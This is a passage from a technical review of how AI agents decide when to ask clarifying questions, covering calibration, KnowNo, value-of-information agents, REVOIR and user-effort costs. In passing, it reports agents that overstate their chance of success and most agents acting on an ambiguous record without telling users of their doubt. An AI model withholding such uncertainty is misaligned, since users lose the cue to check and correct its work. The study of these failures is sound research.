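| The share of repeated answers that agree | 33 | 57 |
| The probability of "true" when asked if the guess is right | 68 | 80 |
| The probability of "true" when asked if the clues allow only this answer | 13 | 5 |

The last method suits decisions about whether to ask, because a guess can be right by luck while other answers still fit the clues. It worked less well with Qwen 2.5 72B, whose gap in the object game was 46 points, about the same as with the other methods.

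The researchers also added exchanges that contained no information, such as a "yes" in reply to "Is this a valid hint?" In the city game, one such exchange raised the average probability Qwen assigned to its guess being correct from 52% to 67%. An agent with a confidence threshold of 0.6 could therefore stop asking after an uninformative exchange. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) proposes a method for this kind of problem that calibrates a model at every turn of a conversation.

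Developers often have little choice in how they measure a model's confidence. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, notes that most commercial models do not reveal their word probabilities, and that repeating every step many times is slow and expensive. That leaves the confidence the model states, which can be far too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had coding models estimate the chance that finished work by the same model was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, while the true rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against a true rate of 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%.

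An agent that used the GPT estimate as its p would put its chance of error at 27% and ask a $1 question only if a mistake cost more than $3.70. With the true error rate of 65%, it should ask whenever a mistake costs more than $1.54. Both thresholds assume that the answer would prevent the mistake.

A designer can correct the average estimate by fitting a formula to past results. This almost eliminated GPT's calibration error, but its estimates barely distinguished successes from failures. Given one of each, the success had the higher estimate only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the correction, most estimates would be close to 35%, so an agent using them would ask the user about nearly every task with the same stakes, or about almost none.

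Models' stated beliefs contain some information about when to ask. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) gave three models instructions from a task in which one person tells another, the worker, which piece to place. All three asked more often when their stated belief was more spread out. When the pieces were shown as pictures, GPT-5 asked on 22.3% of the turns where the human worker had chosen the wrong piece and 11.1% of those where the worker had chosen the right one.

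### KnowNo and its guaranteed success rate

A badly calibrated model can still support a guarantee about how often a robot does the right thing. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) provides such a guarantee with a method called KnowNo. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and KnowNo adds E for "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter, and the probability it gives each letter is that option's score.

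KnowNo uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction to compare these scores with those from 400 earlier scenarios in which a person marked the right option. For a target success rate of 85%, it sets the cutoff at the 341st highest of the 400 right options' scores, so that about 85% of them reach it. The researchers adjust this slightly to allow for an unlucky sample. In a new scenario, KnowNo keeps every option that reaches the cutoff. The robot acts if exactly one option remains and otherwise asks the person to choose. If the cutoff is 0.15, for example, scores of 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one lead to a question, while 0.85 and 0.10 lead to action.

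The method is guaranteed to keep the right option in at least 85% of new scenarios, however inaccurate the scores are. When the researchers replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased toward the letters D and E, the plans were still right 87% of the time. But GPT-3.5's poor calibration led KnowNo to call for help in 86% of scenarios instead of 67%.

The guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same distribution as the 400 examples, the person answers correctly, and the robot can carry out the plan. In tests with a real robot in an office kitchen, the plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot completed the task only 76% of the time.

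KnowNo can also ask a lot of questions. In a test where a robot arm sorted toy food, KnowNo met its target of 75% successful plans by asking at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler rule, which added up the model's raw probabilities, had to ask at 72% of steps to plan equally well. Without asking any questions, the robot completed 38% of trials.

The rule uses neither the error cost nor the interruption cost. Bringing the wrong soda and starting a fire each count as one failure. The guarantee is also an average over all scenarios, so if one scenario in ten involved a fire risk, the robot could fail every one of those and still meet an 85% target. A designer could set a stricter target for dangerous tasks, but would need a separate set of labelled examples for them, and labelling 400 simple examples took the researchers about an hour and a half.

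In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) measured how many of KnowNo's questions were unnecessary, using GPT-4 Turbo and household tasks that included safety hazards. They compared KnowNo with their own planner, which looks up explanations of similar past tasks before it considers the options.

| Method | Right option included | Asked | Asked when the task was clear | Wrong when it did not ask |
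|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, 85% target | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective planning, 85% target | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective planning, no guarantee | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0% | 3.8% |

KnowNo came within half a point of its target, but it asked for help on about half of the clear tasks and was wrong in about a third of the cases where it did not ask. The version of introspective planning without a guarantee had the best results in this test, but nothing guarantees that they would hold elsewhere. *CoFineLLM* (2025) keeps the conformal method and trains the planner to leave fewer options above the cutoff, so that the robot asks less often.

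### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

A clarifying question is useless when the instruction is clear but the robot can't carry it out. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a robot that can recognize this situation. It generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes the results in words. A model then scores the descriptions against the instruction, along with a "none of the above" option. As in KnowNo, the robot acts if a single result reaches the cutoff and asks a clarifying question if several options do. If only "none of the above" reaches it, the robot asks a person to guide its arm and learns from the correction.

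On ambiguous instructions, the questions raised the success rate by 15 percentage points over a version that relied on the model's raw judgment. People had to help at about 6% of steps when the robot was sorting a cup and 5% when it was inserting a block, compared with 16% and 26% for a robot that called for help whenever several copies of its control program disagreed. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single step of help because answering is easier than steering the arm, but nobody measured how much effort a question takes.

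Matsnev similarly has software agents state, at every step, their confidence in their next action and, separately, their uncertainty about the request. Uncertainty is 0 if the request has only one reasonable interpretation, 0.5 if the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent must ask the user if uncertainty is 0.5 or higher. An agent with only one confidence score can't distinguish a vague request from a clear but difficult one.

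Matsnev tested this with five models on shopping and household tasks, removing details from half of the requests. He scored the agents by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of the agent's questions that were needed with the share of vague requests it asked about.

| | One confidence score | One score, remembered between steps | Separate request score | Always asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
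| Shopping | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Household tasks | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The last column follows from half of the requests being vague and is not a result of Matsnev's experiments. The separate score is clearly better than a single one, but an agent that asked every time would do better on shopping and about as well on household tasks. This is partly a weakness of F1, which does not account for the burden of interrupting the user.

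The request threshold also affected models differently. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 cut GPT-5.1's F1 on household tasks from 0.64 to 0.07 but raised DeepSeek-v3.2's from 0.72 to 0.88. A designer who switches models may therefore have to choose the threshold again. The extra instructions may also distract the agent. Across all of Matsnev's benchmarks, average task success fell from 28.6% with a single confidence score to 27.0% with the separate scores.

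### An agent that calculates what a question is worth

Dong and colleagues apply the value-of-information formula at every turn, with a language model supplying the probabilities. In their guessing games, the agent works as follows:

1. The model states a probability for each possible answer to the game.
2. It writes five yes-or-no questions.
3. For each question, it predicts what the user would say if each possible answer were the true one. Combined with the belief, this gives the chance of a yes.
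4. The program adds an imagined reply to the conversation, and the model states its probabilities again. It does this for every reply to every question.
5. From these probabilities, the program works out what each question is worth after its cost, and it either asks the best one or makes its guess.

The process repeats after each real reply, up to a maximum number of questions. Step 4 alone requires about ten new sets of probabilities for each question the user sees. The question cost covers the user's effort but not this computation.

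The researchers tried the method on four tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Task | What the agent has to do | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | identify one of 100 animals | 1 if right |
| Diagnosis | identify one of 15 diseases, using real conversations between doctors and patients | 10 if right |
| Flights | choose the flight a user would prefer from three, after seeing five earlier choices | depends on the user's hidden preferences |
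| Shopping | buy a product from a request with details removed | 0 to 1, as judged by GPT-4o |

They compared it with agents that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, or were told to ask when they judged it necessary. Others asked until their stated confidence reached a threshold, such as 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

Two games show the effect of the stakes. Each question cost 0.05. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions, when the model was 55% confident that the animal was an alpaca. An agent with a 0.9 threshold asked nine more questions and gave the same answer. Those nine questions cost 0.45, but raising the chance of being right from 55% to 90% is worth only 0.35 when the reward is 1. In the diagnosis game, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome with 90% confidence. The value-of-information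 agent calculated that another question was still worth 0.70, so it asked four more and correctly diagnosed constipation.

### How often it won

Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best tuned baseline in 18 of 20 conditions. They do not list all 20 conditions but give detailed results at two question costs. The scores below are rewards minus the cost of questions, and "VoI" is the value-of-information agent.

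| Task and model | Best baseline, cost 0.01 | VoI | Best baseline, cost 0.05 | VoI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and diagnosis, GPT-4.1 | **14.40** | 14.14 | 8.30 | **9.07** |
| Animals and diagnosis, Gemini | 5.96 | **7.38** | 3.79 | **4.05** |
| Flights, GPT-4.1 | 0.32 | **0.35** | 0.22 | **0.25** |
| Flights, Gemini | 0.24 | **0.28** | 0.21 | **0.23** |
| Shopping, GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.54** | 0.52 |
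| Shopping, Gemini | 0.57 | 0.57 | **0.51** | 0.50 |

The best baseline varies with the task and the cost per question. For GPT-4.1 in the guessing games, the best baseline at a cost of 0.01 asked up to 20 questions, and the best at 0.05 asked 10. In the shopping task at 0.05, the best baseline never asked.

The researchers also varied the question cost more widely in the guessing games with Gemini, and tried nine settings for the baselines:

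| Question cost | Best baseline | Its score | VoI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | confidence threshold of 0.9 | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | confidence threshold of 0.9 | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | confidence threshold of 0.5 | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | never ask | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The value-of-information agent has five losses across the two tables. Three are small enough that the researchers may have counted them as matches, which would leave the two losses at high question costs.

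The win of 1.36 is smaller than it looks because the guessing-game scores add up ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the margin is about 0.12 per game. The margin also differs between the tables, and is 0.26 in the detailed results for the same model, task and cost. The loss at a cost of 0.20 may be larger than it looks, because never asking scores 0.70 in the detailed results instead of 0.

Most of the benefit came from diagnosis. At a cost of 0.05 per question, the GPT-4.1 agent beat the best threshold agent by 1.22 points on the diagnosis and by only 0.01 on the ten animal games. Gemini asked an average of 4.2 questions per animal game and guessed correctly 15% of the time, so it lost 0.06 per game. It would have earned 0.01 per game by guessing without asking any questions.

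The value-of-information agent differs from the baselines in more than its stopping rule. It also picks the best of five questions at each turn, while the baselines ask whatever question the model produces. Gemini diagnosed 50% of patients correctly after about seven questions with the value-of-information method, but 30% after ten questions with the fixed-number baseline. Stopping sooner can't explain the higher accuracy, so better questions, or a better way of making the final guess, must account for much of it. A fairer test would let a confidence-threshold agent choose its questions in the same way.

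### What "parameter-free" means

Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because it does not require tuning a confidence threshold, but the experimenter still supplies the question cost, the rewards and the list of possible answers. Suppose a question costs 0.05 and raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by two percentage points. If the reward for a correct diagnosis is 10, the question is worth 0.20 and the agent should ask it. If the reward is 1, the question is worth 0.02 and the agent should not ask it.

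The experimenters also scored the agents with the same costs and rewards, which did not come from users. The reward for a diagnosis was ten times the reward for an animal, and the cost of a question was a twentieth of the reward for an animal. The results therefore show how well the method achieves a given goal, not whether users would be happier with it.

Even so, it is better to set costs and rewards than a confidence threshold, because a designer can estimate costs and rewards from evidence outside the system, such as willingness to pay or the price of a ticket, and can use the same cost of asking a question for many tasks.

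The estimate of the question cost may not need to be very accurate. In the guessing games, when the true cost was 0.05, the GPT-4.1 agent scored 9.07 using that value and 9.10 using 0.01. Gemini was more sensitive, scoring 4.05 with the right cost and 3.68 with the wrong one.

### How poor calibration affects the calculation

If the model's probabilities were right, the value-of-information agent would do at least as well on average as one that never asks, because it asks only when it expects to gain. Its negative score at a cost of 0.20 therefore suggests that it overestimated the value of its questions, although chance may have played a part. Dong and colleagues found that the models were reasonably well calibrated on animals but less so on diagnoses. However, they checked only the probability of the model's top guess, while the formula uses the full probability distribution.

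Overconfidence makes this agent, too, ask too little, and does the most harm when the reward is large. Tuning the confidence threshold can partly compensate, because a designer who sees that the model is wrong too often at 0.9 can raise the threshold to 0.97.

Inconsistent probabilities can make the agent ask too much. The proof that information never has negative value assumes that the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule, which leaves the belief unchanged after a useless question. Here the model generates new probabilities after each imagined reply, and they may be inconsistent with the old ones. Suppose it gives two diseases a probability of 0.5 each, then raises one of them to 0.6 after any reply, even an irrelevant one. With a reward of 10, the agent will value the useless question at 1 point, 20 times its cost.

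The empty exchanges in Zhang and colleagues' games suggest that an agent can overvalue an irrelevant question. In the object game, an empty exchange raised Qwen's stated confidence by 3.4 percentage points on average, which would add 0.34 to the apparent value of a question about a diagnosis. Instead of restating its probabilities, the agent could use Bayes' rule to calculate its new belief from its predictions of how the user would reply under each possible answer. An irrelevant question would then have a value of zero, although the predictions themselves might still be wrong.

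Another limitation is that the agent works from a list of options. Dong and colleagues describe their questions as predefined, to separate the decision to ask from the skill of writing a good question, although their instructions for the guessing games have the model write five new ones each turn. Either way, the agent chooses among a few questions with a fixed set of replies, and in the guessing games it also knows every possible answer in advance. A user who asks for help with a report does not supply a list of everything they might mean. If the right interpretation is missing from the agent's list, the agent gives it no probability and assigns no value to finding it. KnowNo's "option not listed here" at least lets the user indicate that the right interpretation is missing.

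The calculation also assumes that the agent's action is final. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues consider users who can correct a mistake afterwards, in which case asking first can waste effort.

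## REVOIR and acting first when the user can correct

If the user can correct a wrong action, acting also yields information. Someone who asks "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" may mean the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. If the assistant answers for the 1947 film, the user will either be satisfied or reply "I meant the remake", giving the assistant the same information a clarifying question would have. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues based their method, REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), on this observation. When corrections are possible, REVOIR asks a question only if asking is worth more than acting and perhaps being corrected.

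### When a correction can replace a question

The following numbers are invented. The assistant gives the 1947 film a probability of 0.6 and the remake 0.4. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. A question and its reply together cost the user 0.10.

| Can the user correct a wrong answer? | Value of answering first | Value of asking first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, the answer is final | 0.60 | 0.90 | ask |
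| Yes, at a cost of 0.15 | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.94 | 0.90 | answer |
| Yes, at a cost of 0.30 | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.88 | 0.90 | ask |

Correcting an answer takes the user more effort here than replying to a question, because the user has to read the wrong answer first. Answering without asking can still be the better choice, because the user needs to correct only 40% of answers, while every question takes some effort.

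Write k for everything the user loses when the assistant acts wrongly and the user corrects it. The rule for two interpretations still applies, with k as the error cost, so asking is better when

(1 − p)k > c

If the answer is final, the error cost is the full value of a right answer. If the user can correct it, the error cost falls to the effort of reading the wrong answer and explaining the mistake. k also includes any damage that remains after the correction, so the argument doesn't support acting first when nobody can undo the action.

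The benefit also depends on how much the correction reveals. If there are three equally likely interpretations, and each question or correction subtracts 0.10 from the value, asking is worth 0.90. Acting first is worth 0.93 if a dissatisfied user explains what they meant. If the user says only "no", the second attempt is right half the time, and acting first is worth 0.60. A second "no" and a third attempt would raise this to 0.90, the same as asking, but REVOIR's calculation includes only the next correction.

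### How REVOIR estimates the two values

REVOIR uses a language model for every estimate. When a user asks a factual question, it works as follows:

1. The model proposes up to five interpretations and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Dividing each score by the total gives the weights that make up the belief.
2. The model writes an answer and scores it under each interpretation. The weighted average, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the value of the answer before any correction.
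3. For each interpretation, the model plays a user who meant it and writes that user's correction. REVOIR updates the weights, writes a new answer and scores it. It multiplies the average result, minus the cost of the correction, by the chance of a correction, and adds this to the value from step 2.
4. The model writes five clarifying questions and predicts the reply to each under every interpretation. REVOIR calculates the value of acting after each reply, averages the results, and subtracts the cost of the question and the reply.
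5. REVOIR asks the best question if it is worth more than acting. Otherwise it gives the answer.

It skips step 3 if the answer is final. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" for the average value after the reply, whereas Howard uses it for the improvement over acting now, as do Dong and colleagues. Both definitions lead to the same choice, but under REVOIR's definition a useless question can have a high value of information because the assistant would do well without asking it.

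To save computation, REVOIR sets the chance of a correction at one minus the largest weight, which is 0.4 in the Santa example. This overvalues acting when an answer partly fits several interpretations. Suppose a vague answer scores 0.5 under each of five equally likely interpretations, and a free correction would lead to a perfect answer, which scores 1. The chance of a correction is then set at 0.8, so acting is valued at 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.3. That is more than a perfect answer is worth, so REVOIR acts instead of asking. A free question would have led to a perfect answer, but a user who accepts the vague answer gets only 0.5.

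Dong and colleagues gave every question the same fixed cost, but REVOIR bases the cost of a message on its length. The user sets one budget for the number of words they will read in a message and another for the number they will write. A message within its budget has no cost. Beyond that, the cost rises linearly and reaches 1, the value of a perfect answer, at twice the budget. The main experiments used budgets of 100 words for the assistant's messages and 50 for the user's, so a 120-word question has a cost of 0.2 and a 75-word reply has a cost of 0.5.

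A word budget is probably easier for a user to choose than a price in dollars. But it adds no penalty for a 20-word question that interrupts a meeting, or for a tenth short question after nine others.

### Results on ambiguous factual questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions with a reference answer for each meaning. GPT-4o-mini simulated a user who had one meaning in mind, and also scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The assistant could ask up to ten questions. In one version, its answer was final, and in the other, the user could correct it up to five times. The table gives averages per conversation for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model.

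| Method | Questions, answer final | Correctness | Questions + corrections, user can correct | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | not tested | – |
| REVOIR, smallest word budgets | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 + 1.25 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest word budgets | 5.57 | 0.553 | 2.58 + 1.27 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, smallest word budgets | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 + 1.39 | 0.560 |
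| Ask until uncertainty is below a threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 + 1.95 | 0.541 |
| Model decides for itself | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 + 0.64 | 0.568 |

When the user could correct it, REVOIR asked about half as many questions. The total number of questions and corrections was lower at the largest budgets (3.85 instead of 5.57) but slightly higher at the smallest (2.24 instead of 1.94). The other methods in the table all asked more questions when corrections were possible, though some of those questions may have come after a correction, in conversations that would otherwise have ended. The model that decided for itself asked more even though it was told that it could answer sooner and rely on corrections.

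The differences in correctness are small. The model scored only 0.619 when it saw the reference answer and just had to rephrase it. With final answers and the smallest budgets, REVOIR's questions raised correctness by 0.042, or about 0.022 per question. Answering at once is therefore better than REVOIR at that setting if a question costs the user more than about 2% of the value of a perfect answer. The largest budgets led to 3.6 more questions and added only 0.016 to correctness. REVOIR also processed four to eight times as much text as the model that decided for itself, which its cost formula does not include.

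The experiment did not test the simplest way of acting first, which is to never ask and rely entirely on corrections, so it is unclear how much REVOIR's remaining questions contributed. The closest evidence comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, which almost stopped asking under most methods, including REVOIR, when corrections were possible. REVOIR still generally scored highest among the methods that could ask.

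REVOIR did better with larger models. With Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4-mini, it gave more correct answers than the models did when they decided for themselves. When answers were final, information gain and the uncertainty threshold gave nearly as many correct answers as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best when it answered without any conversation. When asked about *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from four versions. Long answers like this outscored every method that asked questions, under scoring that did not penalize length. Listing every possibility is often a good response to an ambiguous factual question, but it doesn't work for a task like booking a flight, where the assistant has to choose one.

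### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also varied how much GPT-5.4-mini reasoned when it decided for itself whether to ask. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its correctness improved only a little and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers infer that the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether the user could help. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) found that reasoning models asked for missing information in only about 25% of incomplete math problems, and in about 50% when instructed to ask.

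In other experiments, reasoning made models more cautious. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) gave language models excerpts from conversations in which one person tells another what to build in Minecraft. An older model, Llama 2 13B, asked 276 questions normally and 303 when told to think step by step. Adding a worked example raised this to 327, but the example ended with a question, so the model may have imitated it.

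Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents requests such as canceling a named person's flight reservation. The search results showed one matching reservation but listed the total as two. With low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b looked up the second record in under 10% of runs. With high effort, it did so in over 90% and went ahead with the action in under 5%. When there was only one match, it still acted almost every time.

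The search result contained a sign of the ambiguity, and an agent that reasons more is more likely to notice it. An ambiguous factual question often contains no such sign, and the model can always produce a plausible answer. This difference may explain the conflicting results, though neither study tested it. A developer who raises the reasoning effort to get better answers should check whether this changes how often the assistant asks for clarification.

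### Results on household tasks

The second REVOIR experiment used ADAPT, a benchmark in which a simulated robot makes breakfast for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The score is the share of the relevant preferences that the meal satisfies. REVOIR kept a separate probability for each of 16 possible preferences. It valued a plan by predicting the resulting state of the kitchen and checking that state against each preference. Each question cost 0.0005, so REVOIR asked whenever it expected asking to raise the score by more than 0.05 percentage points. The table gives results for new users, whose preferences were in neither the training data nor the examples given to REVOIR.

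| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| Model decides for itself | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Model trained to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users' preferences | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Model told the user's preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

For users who were not new, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences and the trained model 44.1%. In both cases, REVOIR asked roughly a fifth as many questions as the trained model. The result for new users is a fairer comparison, because REVOIR's examples for the other users included their own preferences.

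REVOIR's rule for asking probably explains only part of its improvement. A version that tracked whole sets of preferences, instead of one preference at a time, used the same rule and asked a similar number of questions. Without examples, it satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than the model that decided for itself. Much of the improvement therefore came from tracking each preference separately.

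REVOIR looks only one question ahead and can't yet mix questions with actions that leave the task unfinished. In this experiment it had to ask all its questions before it started to cook, while the other methods could ask at any point. If it found halfway through that there was no non-dairy milk, it could not ask what to use instead. The user could not correct the meal either, so the experiment does not test acting first.

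### Help before acting and help afterwards

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on that idea in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, which tests agents that operate a desktop computer. They rewrote ambiguous instructions to state what each task's automatic check required. They compared this with giving the agent the original instruction and letting it retry up to five times after a failure, with or without feedback from a simulated user.

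| Share of attempts that succeeded | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 57.6% | 70.2% | 50.8% |
| Clarified instruction | 68.1% | 73.1% | 55.5% |
| Retries, told only that it had failed | 64.5% | 73.2% | 62.3% |
| Retries with specific feedback | 73.0% | 77.4% | 72.7% |

Specific feedback after a failure worked best for all three models, perhaps partly because some ambiguities become apparent only during the task. But the comparison with clarified instructions favors feedback, which came with extra attempts, no penalty for failed ones, and a simulated user who could see the results of the check. The conditions in the last two rows allow the same number of retries, so the difference between them, 4 to 10 percentage points, better measures the effect of the feedback itself.

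People also act first when mistakes are easy to correct. The human builders in Madge and colleagues' Minecraft conversations hardly ever asked what an ambiguous phrase referred to. They often placed the blocks and then invited correction by asking "like that?" They did ask beforehand about missing details such as color or orientation. Acting first sometimes went badly. One builder misunderstood "the same thing on the other side" and had to make extensive changes. The study did not measure whether asking first would have saved time.

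### When the user does not correct the mistake

The case for acting first depends on users noticing and correcting mistakes. In the Santa example with a correction cost of 0.15, acting first beats asking only if the user corrects more than 88% of wrong answers. A user who wanted the remake may not realize that "Edmund Gwenn" is wrong unless the answer identifies the film.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated user by having people read conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 conversations, but rejected only 8 of the 18 answers that it had rejected. Six of the answers that people accepted conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users may therefore miss misreadings that the simulated user corrects. REVOIR also held up when the simulated user sometimes gave unhelpful replies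 such as "Just go with your best guess", but that test did not cover mistakes that users fail to notice.

Records of real use have a similar gap. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions with coding agents and could count only the problems that developers corrected in the conversation. Developers fix some small errors themselves without telling the agent, which could mistake their silence for approval.

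A correction can also fail to convey what the user wants. In one session in *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of conversations with coding agents, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections. Corrections can be ambiguous too, since a user who cancels the six o'clock flight may object to the hour or to the airline. Robotics researchers met this problem when they treated a person's push on a robot as evidence of what it should do. According to *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a push may change parts of the movement that the person did not mean to change. Participants preferred a robot that learned about only one aspect of the task from each correction, and said they had less to undo with it.

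An assistant can also learn a lot from a correction. The assistant in *AssistanceZero* (2025) helped people build structures out of blocks. After a person removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others itself, which impressed participants. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained with a simpler method.

Users are more likely to correct a mistake if the assistant says what it was unsure about. Zhao and colleagues told 13 agents that their action was reversible and gave them a tool to undo it. Agents that had previously held back acted more often. But of the 12 that acted when the search reported a second match, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted. When an agent didn't mention the doubt, the user had little reason to check whether it had chosen the right record.

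## What a question demands of the user on long tasks, and when to ask it

REVOIR bases a question's cost on its length, but two short questions can take very different amounts of work to answer. A developer can answer "Python 3.11 or 3.12?" in a few seconds. To answer "Which time zone does the billing system use?", the same developer may have to search old documents for ten minutes, and someone in marketing may not be able to answer it.

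Suppose the user's time is worth $30 an hour and the answer would prevent an expected loss of $4. A choice between two options that takes 15 seconds costs about $0.13, so the assistant should ask. A question that takes 12 minutes to answer costs $6, so it should not. Expertise affects both sides of the comparison. If the user can supply the answer with probability a, and the assistant otherwise acts on its guess, it should ask when

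a(1 − p)L > c

If a beginner thinks about a question for two minutes and knows the answer one time in five, asking costs $1 of the beginner's time for a benefit of $0.80. The assistant should therefore guess when working with the beginner, but ask an expert who can answer immediately.

### Measured effort and the user's expertise

Few researchers have timed people's answers. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) reports a user study of two ways to find out which program someone wants. One offered a few options with descriptions, and the other asked about specific inputs and outputs. People answered the multiple-choice questions significantly more accurately. They were also 38 seconds faster on average in one type of task, but not significantly faster in the others. Offering options may therefore help mainly by reducing wrong answers.

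Developers of coding agents could use their logs to measure how long users take to answer questions. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) measures the time between the agent's last action before a user's message and its first action afterwards. This includes the time the user spends inspecting the agent's work, so it overstates the effort of answering.

Schott, Hienert and colleagues (2026), in *I don't know anything about laptops!*, had 251 people answer an automated adviser's questions about the laptop they wanted, including its memory and processor. When asked afterwards what would have helped, 49% of novices and 15% of experts mentioned confusion about technical terms or features. Among novices, the share was 60% when the adviser gave only technical specifications and 34% when it also explained each feature and said whether a specification was basic or high-end. Experts rated all versions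 about equally, so designers can probably include short explanations for everyone.

Guessing a user's expertise from their messages is risky. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) reports that novices taking a test with an assistant's help often copied the test questions almost word for word, so their long, jargon-filled messages made them look more expert than they were. An assistant that judged expertise by wording might ask these users its hardest questions.

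Easy questions can have a less obvious drawback. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people an assistant that recommended things like an apartment or a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions with two options each, and only 17% of that half felt that answering took extra effort. In both groups, two thirds of the recommendations broke one of the user's stated requirements, for example by proposing a lock that would arrive too late.

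| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and asked for fewer changes based on personal taste. But they also accepted more faulty recommendations, especially when the fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about. If one recommendation in ten contained a $50 mistake, the extra 13 percentage points of acceptance would cost 0.1 × 0.13 × $50 = $0.65 per recommendation, several times the cost of a 15-second answer. Zheng and colleagues could not separate the effect of being asked from the effect of receiving a recommendation that matched the answers.

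### Training an agent to ask for less effort

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, included the user's effort in an agent's training. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns the most reward. A simulated user had the full description of each task, while the agent usually saw a vague version, which for coding tasks averaged 11 words instead of 194. The simulated user graded each question by the effort of answering it:

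| Effort | What the user has to do | Effect on the agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | give an answer that is in the full description | +0.05 in total if every question is low-effort |
| Medium | think about the question, then say "I don't know" | −0.1 per question |
| High | do extra work, such as reading documentation or code | −0.5 per question |

The agent also earned a reward for the task itself and another for following the user's stated preferences about questions. If completing the task earns 1 point, a high-effort question is worth asking only when it raises the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. A low-effort question has no penalty, so the grades don't account for the interruption itself.

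The training formula limits the total reward to between 0 and 1. An agent that fails a task completely therefore gets 0 whether it asked one high-effort question or ten. The penalties discourage bad questions only on tasks where the agent at least partly succeeds.

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model, on two kinds of task. In one, the model had to find which functions in a program needed changing to fix a reported bug. In the other, it had to answer research questions by searching a collection of documents. The table gives results for vague requests.

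| | Before training | After training | Trained without the effort reward | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right functions (score out of 100) | 38.6 | 56.3 | 53.4 | 55.8 |
| Low-effort coding sessions | 43.7% | 75.6% | 37.8% | 36.6% |
| Research questions answered correctly | 18.2% | 26.6% | 23.0% | 22.5% |
| Low-effort research sessions | 37.6% | 47.7% | 44.8% | 43.2% |

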